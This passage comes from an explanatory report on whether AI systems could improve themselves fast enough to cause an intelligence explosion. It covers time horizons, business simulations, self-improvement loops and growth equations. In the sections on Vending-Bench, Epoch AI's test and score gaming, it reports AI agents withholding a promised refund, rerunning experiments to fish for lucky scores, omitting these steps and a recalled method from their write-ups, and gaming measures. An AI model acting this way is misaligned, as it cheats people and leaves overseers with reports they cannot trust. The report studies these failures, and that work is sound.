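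How much shorter the 80% horizon is than the 50% horizon depends on how gradually success falls as tasks get longer. The agent in the example had a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. If k were 0.6 instead of 1, its 50% horizon would still be eight hours, but its 80% horizon would be only about 48 minutes.

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer because tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if it had always succeeded on the mixed third, its success rate would have been only about 67%. It could reach 80% only on shorter tasks, because few of those were too hard for it.

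Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the fitted curve. Performance on very easy tasks strongly affects the fit, and for recent models this tends to make the slope too shallow. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to the agent with horizons of eight hours and two hours, its horizons would become 5.2 hours and four hours.

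### From test tasks to real work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. Most projects are messier because they depend on earlier conversations, knowledge that nobody has written down, and other people's opinions of the result.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI published agents' results on research tasks from its own staff. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, the agents complete 46% of the tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. The two reports are compatible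 because an agent that can do some tasks lasting several days may still fail at many shorter ones.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the company's data to argue that the usual charts badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon for real research tasks at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

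Naam is right that people shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can hand over, but his ratios are less certain. His benchmark figures are estimates converted from scores on a general index of AI capability, not direct measurements by METR. The human times may not be comparable either. METR times people who are new to a task, and an employee who already knows the code might need two hours for something that takes a newcomer a day. If OpenAI's figures use the employee's time, the same agent will appear to have a much shorter horizon.

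Some of the real tasks may also be impossible, as Naam discusses. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. This could make the 80% horizon much shorter for reasons that have little to do with the agent's planning.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six current models on its own everyday work and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index, so the gap between tests and real work persists in current systems.

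Judgement seems to explain much of it. METR's November study also included work without checkable answers. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best models' test designs improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in about a year.

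In June, METR (2026) saw a similar weakness in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. That is a serious mistake for a planner, because every later subgoal depends on what it is aiming for.

### Running a business on a budget

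Few of these tasks require an agent to manage money over a long period. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench to measure this ability. In the original 2025 version, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. It has to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices, refill the machine and collect the cash. Each job is easy, but the agent has to keep doing all of them for up to 2,000 messages.

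Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the simulation, but in its worst run it ended with less than it started with. Agents often failed after a small misunderstanding, such as assuming that an order had arrived when it was still on its way. Some never recovered. One decided that the business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Andon Labs found no clear link between these breakdowns and the moment an agent's memory filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

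Vending-Bench 2, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year and adds late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end. GPT-5.1 averaged about $1,500, partly because it trusted suppliers too much and paid high prices, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly eight times as much. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so current agents can probably do much better.

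Opus 4.6 earned some of its money dishonestly. For example, it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance, so this is weak evidence for a drive that appears unprompted. But it does show that an agent with a simple financial goal may treat other people's claims on the money as obstacles.

Real customers are harder to manage than simulated ones. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold goods below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. To rent computers or hire people, an agent also needs a way to pay and someone willing to deal with it.

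An agent doing AI research inside a company mostly avoids this problem, because the company supplies the money and compute as long as people think the agent's work is worth the cost. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. The agent still has to decide which experiments to use the compute on, and that takes the kind of judgement that METR found lacking in agents on its open-ended tasks.

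## Whether AI systems can improve themselves

The third step of the argument is that a machine can work on better AI. An agent inside an AI company already has money, computers and code to start from, so this step depends mostly on whether the agent can do the research. AI systems already improve parts of themselves. But people use "self-improvement" for everything from a chatbot correcting its own draft to a machine designing its successor, and success at one is weak evidence for the other.

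### What changes, and who checks the changes

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 research papers by what the system improves and how closely people supervise it. A system can improve:

- an answer, by criticising its own draft and revising it. The improvement ends with the task.
- the harness, which is the code around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. These changes last, and people can read them.
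- the model's weights, through training on examples or scores that the model itself produced.
- the research process, by proposing ideas, running experiments and writing up the results. This may end up improving a different model.

Only 139 of the papers cover automated research, compared with 393 on improvement while a system is in use and 340 on training. Another 318 are about the evaluator, meaning whatever decides that one version is better than another, such as a set of software tests, a person or another model.

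Revising an answer is the weakest kind of self-improvement. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) doesn't count it as recursive, because recursive self-improvement requires the system to keep its changes and use the revised version in later work. Chen, Wang and Qu report that models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make an answer worse. Nearly all newer systems therefore check their work against something external, such as the result of running a program.

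Human supervision also varies. A person may review every change, as when a programmer reads an assistant's code. In nearly all the papers, software scores the changes automatically, while people check the outcome and decide what to release. In a fully closed loop, the system makes, tests and applies changes with no human review. Few papers study closed loops, and even fewer study systems that can rewrite their own definition of "better". The survey could include only published work, so it may miss the most advanced systems inside companies.

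### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber first described a completely closed loop in 2003. He named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself. The machine starts with a program for its ordinary work, a measure of success, such as the total reward it can expect over its lifetime, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own program and its surroundings. It then works as follows:

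1. One part of the program does the ordinary work while another part searches through possible proofs.
2. The search looks for a proof that installing some new program now would bring more expected reward than keeping the current program and continuing to search.
3. When the search finds such a proof, the machine installs the new program and carries on from there.

Suppose the machine sorts records and has a year left to run. It finds a sorting method that gives the same output but saves two minutes a day and takes ten minutes to install. After five days, the new method will have saved as much time as it took to install. If the machine can also prove that waiting for a better method would not bring more reward, it makes the switch. The machine can rewrite any part of its program, including the proof search, so it can also become better at finding improvements.

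Such proofs are out of reach for a modern AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The effect depends on how developers trained the model and which tasks it gets, so a tool that helps in one setup may confuse an agent in another. A proof would have to derive the behaviour of billions of weights from axioms that nobody knows how to write, and also predict what users will ask for.

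Even with the right axioms, the machine would miss some good changes. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, and "this rewrite would help" could be one of them. The number of possible proofs also grows exponentially with their length, and the General Problem Solver failed because of the same kind of growth.

### Testing instead of proof

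The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the proof and tries each change out. It is a coding agent that edits its own harness, while the model inside stays the same. Zhang and colleagues began with an agent that could only run commands and edit files, and repeated this loop 80 times:

1. Software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at a coding test and proposes a new feature.
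3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent takes the coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents makes the search less likely to get stuck, since a change that lowers the score now may make a better one possible later.

The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, better ways to handle long records and a procedure for reviewing their own solutions. Zhang and colleagues got worse results from a version in which the original agent made every change, and from another that kept no archive and always built on the latest agent.

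This was real self-improvement, but of only part of the system. The loop could not change the model's weights, which would have been too expensive, or the rules for choosing parents. It also relied on the assumption that an agent that codes better is better at improving itself. That is plausible when improvement means editing code, but less so when it means choosing a research direction.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. Software scores each version, and the best versions become the starting material for further changes. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training its Gemini models, which made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini models, so it had sped up the training of the models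 it was built on, though the gain was very small. If each round cut training time by another 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve it.

Later systems can change more of themselves. According to *RecurSciBench* (2026), HyperAgents can rewrite its own strategy for finding improvements, and SIA can change both its harness and its model's weights. Agents have also become better at post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. In March, *ImportAI 449* (2026) reported that the best score on PostTrainBench, a test of this skill, had risen from 9.9% to 23.2% in about six months.

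In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model called Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes the instructions as fairly underspecified, so Sol must have worked out many of the details itself. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page technical description of the models doesn't mention Sol's contribution. That makes it hard to judge how much of the work people did.

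### An agent that rewrites research agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine used coding as a stand-in for the ability to improve AI. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured that ability more directly in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They work at Weco AI, which develops research agents. Their system, AIDE², has two loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent gets a program and a number to improve, such as the accuracy of a model that the program trains. It edits the program repeatedly until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then submits one version. Software scores that version on data the agent has not seen. The agent's grade is its average score over all the tasks:

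g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_t

Here a is the agent, T is the number of tasks and r_t is the agent's score on the hidden data for task t. The tasks include training models, solving hard combinatorial puzzles and improving the harnesses of other agents.

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one. If the new version gets a higher grade, it replaces the previous best. Every version has the same budget, so a larger budget can't explain a higher grade.

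Srikanth and colleagues compared the results with those of the agent they started from, a stripped-down version of an older system, and those of the company's own product, an agent its staff had developed over two years. In the main run, the company's product also did all the rewriting, so the improved agents were not yet improving themselves, although each rewrite started from the best of them so far.

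During the eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-built agent. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

Luck alone could produce similar figures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that if all 99 rewrites were useless and their grades differed only through random error, a loop would still accept about 4.2 of them on average, because a few would get lucky scores. AIDE²'s three runs accepted an average of 4.3. If the random errors were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.03, luck would also be expected to raise the best grade by about 0.075, which is the rise in the main run. The real errors may be smaller, since Srikanth and colleagues ran each task several times and averaged the scores.

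The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that weren't used to choose the rewrites, so luck in the selection can't explain the results. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. One benchmark, making a weather-forecasting program more accurate, was unlike any of the tasks in the loop. The final agent found a similar improvement in all three of its attempts, while the human-built agent found a comparable one at most once. The gains weren't steady, though, since an agent from halfway through the run did better than the final one on two of the benchmarks.

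Most of the changes were sensible engineering. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and reread its entire history at every step. The final agent used five strategies and regularly tried a different one on the best solution. It also read short summaries instead of the full history, which made a typical request to the model 7 to 50 times shorter and left more money for further attempts. Some additions did nothing. For example, one rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, but it never changed a choice.

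### Was the improved agent better at improving?

Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from about halfway through the main run and had two outer agents rewrite it, one a copy of that improved agent and the other the human-built agent. Each outer agent had three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 when the improved agent did the rewriting and 0.782 when the human-built agent did.

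The improved agent reached roughly its final level after about 20 steps, and the human-built one after about 40. Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and more would have been too expensive. Matching an agent that took people two years to develop is still an achievement, but it doesn't show that the next round of improvement would be faster.

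For the test to be fair, both improvers had to start with the same agent. Suppose anyone working on agent A would add 10 points, while anyone working on agent B would add 80. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one will look eight times as good even though the two are equally skilled.

Few studies run such a test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver, only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with equal budgets. The later improver did better in three of those, and the fourth had mixed results. In a system called MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

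A machine can therefore sometimes improve the way it improves itself, at least for one round and on tasks that software can score. This doesn't show that such gains compound. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November 2026 review, concludes that researchers have not yet built a full mechanism that turns progress on research tasks into lasting gains in research ability. Only 22% of the 90 studies independently checked the results of two or more complete runs, so some of the published gains may come from a single lucky run.

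### Rediscovering a human training method

The agents in AIDE² started with a working program and had to improve it. Epoch AI tested whether a model could come up with a new training method from scratch. It chose a recent method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

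Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous measure, but it made training much slower. It achieved only 15% when the comparison used equal training times and excluded score gains that broke the rules. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

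Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but left this out of its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that models have trouble both coming up with research ideas and carrying them out.

This is good evidence that models from mid-2026 could not reliably invent training methods, but it comes from a single hard task. Epoch AI picked a human idea that had worked. Human researchers also try many ideas that fail, and nobody knows how often a skilled team would find something as good as SDPO with the same computing time.

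### Two unpublished research papers

Kirgis and colleagues went further and gave agents research questions with no numerical score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and computing time for experiments.

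The papers' original authors then graded the results on the conference's scale, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave one agent's paper a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The researchers also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

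The agents did much worse when those ideas ran into problems. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few possible warning signs on small or artificial datasets and found that they didn't work. It then concluded that no such sign could work, which one of the human authors called "a huge leap".

Feedback from a separate AI reviewer didn't help the agents much. It rejected every draft they sent, and they mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to start again. Both agents used less than half of their $3,000, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

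Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. The model found better data but otherwise failed in similar ways, and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. The problem was therefore probably not just the model or harness.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers, who include Narayanan and Kapoor, also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They tried to limit the effect of their views by giving the agents generous budgets and publishing the reviews. The scores were also so low, at 1 or 2 out of 6, that only a large bias would change the verdict. The small sample is a bigger weakness, and developers have since released stronger models. Even so, the agents failed at much the same kind of judgement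 that METR found lacking in Claude Mythos 5.

### Why cheap scoring matters

The loops that work best all get a quick and fairly reliable score for every attempt. This makes up for poor judgement, because a system can try many mediocre ideas and keep the few that help. Suppose one change in a hundred is useful. If each test takes five minutes, the system finds a useful change about every eight hours. If each test takes a week, it finds one about every two years, so choosing what to test matters far more.

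Training races are popular tests of AI research for this reason. In one, the goal is to train a small language model to a set quality in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave several models a training setup that needed 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the others, even without internet access, but no model found a fundamentally new method. People have sometimes found such methods. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's weights that came out of original research and cut the training time in the same kind of race by 21%.

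A reliable way to score open-ended research would probably change this, because developers could use it to train agents as they now use software tests. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments rejected both papers every time and found many of the same faults as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so the experiments don't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

### How a system can game its own score

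A system that keeps whatever raises its score will also keep changes that raise the score without improving anything. The simplest way to do this is to exploit luck. In Epoch AI's test, both models reran nearly identical training and picked out good results. Their reasoning identified this as a way to inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

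A system can also score well on a measure without doing well at what the measure stands for. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, then put those programs into real training runs to see how much of the gain remained. The starting agent gamed the measure in 55% of cases, the final agent in 32% and the human-built one in 39%. This is encouraging because the loop had not selected for honesty. The loop chose agents by their scores on data they could not see, which may have helped. But at a rate of 32%, someone still has to check the work.

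Keeping the test data hidden does not correct for a biased evaluator. If a model that prefers long answers chooses the changes, and a similar model marks the final test, each round of longer answers will look like progress even on new questions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a study in which a model judging its own outputs accepted more and more of them while their true accuracy stayed the same.

The risk is greatest when the system can change its own evaluator. That happened in 14 of the 90 studies, and eight of those reported no fixed outside standard for the changes. A rising score in such a loop could simply mean the test has become easier.

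## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

An improvement loop can slow down even when its score measures real progress. The fourth step of the argument, that each improvement makes the next one easier, holds only if the extra research that better AI can do outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Most recent attempts to compare the two start from an equation that economists use to study technological progress.

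### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the quality of the software. If next year's methods need a third as much compute to train an equally good model, A has tripled.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour, roughly the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
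- λ measures how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, that takes four times as many, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If the number of researchers is fixed and β is 1, the growth rate halves every time A doubles.

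*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists, is the main evidence that β is positive. It found that steady progress in several fields had required more and more research. The finding can also be used to compare λ with β. If progress stays steady while research grows, the extra research must exactly offset the extra difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio λ/β is then the number of times the technology doubles each time research doubles.

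Bloom and his co-authors measured research in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues point out that the ratio is lower when only labour grows, which is the relevant case for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

### When the researchers are software

Suppose AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then L = C · A, where C is the compute available for running AI researchers and A is how efficiently the software uses it. Putting this into the equation gives

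dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). With C fixed, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the growth rate rises by 23% with each doubling. If the two values are the other way round, it falls by 19%.

Progress therefore accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β, called the "returns to research effort", is greater than 1. If r equals 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If r is below 1, AI keeps improving, but at a falling rate.

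*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β, which this report calls p. This report's r and p both have a threshold of 1, but their values usually differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, then r is 2 and p is 1.3.

The equation treats better software as more researchers, so Ord describes the result as a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. More researchers are not always a good substitute for better ones. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would probably contribute very little to AI research. But AI progress includes gains in ability as well as efficiency, so an equation that counts only efficiency could understate how fast AI would improve.

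### How quickly the pace would rise

Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference, m = λ−β. The growth rate g is proportional to A^m, so it changes at the rate dg/dt = m · g². The solution is

g = g₀ / (1 − m · g₀ · t)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start and t is the time since then. If software quality starts out doubling every year, g₀ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If it starts out tripling every year, g₀ is about 1.10. The pace is ten times the original when the bottom of the fraction has fallen to 0.1, which happens after 0.9/(m · g₀) years.

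| m | Pace at the start | Time until the pace is tenfold | Gain in software quality by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Doubling every year | 6.5 years | 100,000-fold |
| 0.5 | Tripling every year | 1.6 years | 100-fold |
| 0.39 | Doubling every 4.5 months | 15 months | About 370-fold |

The last row uses the same values as the estimate that a year's worth of progress could take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues get 17 months instead of 15 because they treat 4.5 months as the actual length of the first doubling. In the table, 4.5 months is how long a doubling would take at the starting pace, and the first doubling takes less time than that because the pace rises during it.

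As the last column shows, with an m of 0.2 the software has to become 100,000 times better on the same chips before progress is ten times as fast. Nobody knows how much the software can improve, but if the limit were a thousandfold, progress would never be more than about four times as fast as it was at the start.

Taken literally, the formula also implies that software quality becomes infinite after 7.2 years in the first row and 1.8 years in the second. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes this. A curve can describe several years of progress well and then stop fitting as the software approaches some limit.

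### Estimates of r

The most widely used estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They took the number of papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models as a stand-in for the amount of research, and compared it with earlier estimates of how fast the software in each field had improved. They then used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

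The central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. For language models the estimate is 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning is 0.38 to 2.71. The data therefore favour acceleration in all three fields, but rule out a slowdown with reasonable confidence only in language models.

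Even that depends on whether papers are a good measure of research. Language models use ideas from other fields, and a count of language papers misses the work behind them. For example, the residual connection, a shortcut between the layers of a network, came largely from computer vision. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement in each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

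The likely errors could make the estimates of r too low or too high. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of research and raise r. The estimates also leave out most improvements made after pretraining, and counting them could raise r too. But companies were adding chips very quickly during the same years, and some progress that looks like better software may have been possible only because of those chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

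Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without using papers. Each year between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training improved about threefold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending. The resulting r is about 0.96, slightly below the threshold. This method has a similar weakness, since it leaves out what OpenAI learned from outside researchers.

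Other estimates are also scattered around 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. Chess is a small field, but ratings of chess programs give a much more detailed record of progress than anything available for language models. An intelligence explosion seems a little less likely given that the field with the best data has an estimate below 1.

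The timing is even less certain than r. Ho and Whitfill's method gives an average λ of 1.40 and an average β of 1.01 across the three fields. That λ would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers normally duplicate some work. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the data can't determine λ and β separately, and hope that their ratio, r, is more reliable. But the time to a tenfold pace depends on the difference between λ and β. If both were half as large, r would still be 1.39, and the 15 months in the table would become 30.

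### Whether experiments need more chips

More AI researchers would also need more compute for experiments, which the calculation has so far left out. A company's stock of chips doesn't grow when its software improves.

A simple way to include this is to let research input equal K^(2/3) · L^(1/3), where K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour. The exponents are the rough shares of compute and labour in research spending. Doubling both doubles research input, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill show that progress then accelerates only if r/3 is greater than 1. Dividing by three lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and their estimate for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42, both well below 1.

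This large change comes from a single assumption about σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a company short of chips can make up for the shortage with researchers who choose and design their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers eventually have nothing useful to do. The formula with exponents of two-thirds and one-third is the case where σ is exactly 1.

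Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute and researchers are good substitutes. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. With a σ that high, the condition for an explosion is again that r is greater than 1.

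They then changed one assumption, supposing that results from small models don't carry over to large ones, so useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. In this version, the number of near-frontier experiments researchers can run is the compute for research divided by the compute for training the company's main models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

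An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But if they did, progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply, and the other uses the price of an experiment close to the size of the largest models, which rose faster than wages. In both cases, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Buyers who spend a growing share on something as it gets cheaper are probably using it to replace something else, whereas buyers who do so as it gets more expensive probably can't do without it.

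Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the version with near-frontier experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of possible experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The version with ordinary compute has better data, but adding the size of the main models to the calculation changed its answer completely, which shouldn't happen if that version is correct.

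Better software can also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a training method becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given quality, so the number of experiments can grow along with the number of researchers. This helps if researchers can keep learning from models of that quality, but not if they must always test ideas at the scale of the company's largest models, because an experiment that size still takes the same chips for the same time.

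There is some evidence that scale matters a lot. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 of that gain came from changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute. If future improvements are similar, researchers could miss them in small experiments, but a company that already has enormous data centres could still benefit from them.

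A bottleneck can also leave room for a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, which makes labour and compute mild complements. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold, enough to fit ten years of progress into four months. With the σ of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI output and human effort in software development, a formula of the same kind gave a limit of 26%. How strongly compute and labour complement each other therefore matters more than whether they do. Forethought notes that it had no good estimate of that strength when it did the calculation. The two estimates from Whitfill and Wu are too far apart to provide one.

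### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

The basic equation also assumes that AI has already taken over all the research, and that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

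In Tadepalli's model, a software-driven explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster while the company waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same number of AI researchers over more tasks. AI never takes over all the work in this model, but an explosion is still possible if the human share shrinks fast enough.

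Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year, and gets 1.07. (Both are natural logarithms, so 0.92 means that efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year.)

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks behind them. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. He counts only the 46% of horizon growth that another study attributes to better software. This gives capability a value of 3.45, far above the threshold.

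Both estimates have large uncertainty, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from plausible ranges, and both values were above 1 in 49% of them. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published estimates and the data are too poor for a precise probability.

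Efficiency had a lower value than capability in 80% of the draws. Public discussion is mostly about what AI can do, and METR's newest results, with horizons doubling even faster than Tadepalli assumed, would raise the capability value further. In his model that wouldn't make an explosion much more likely, because efficiency would still be the constraint. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of more than ten.

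The model is still an incomplete test of the fourth step. It leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which might prevent an explosion even if both values are above 1. It also treats AI that is better than any human at a task, such as choosing research directions, as just a cheaper way of doing the task. If superhuman research taste made a large difference, an explosion could be more likely than the model implies. The conversion from time horizons assumes that AI can do a research task if it can do a test task of the same length, although agents do much worse on real work than on METR's tasks.

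### How long each round takes

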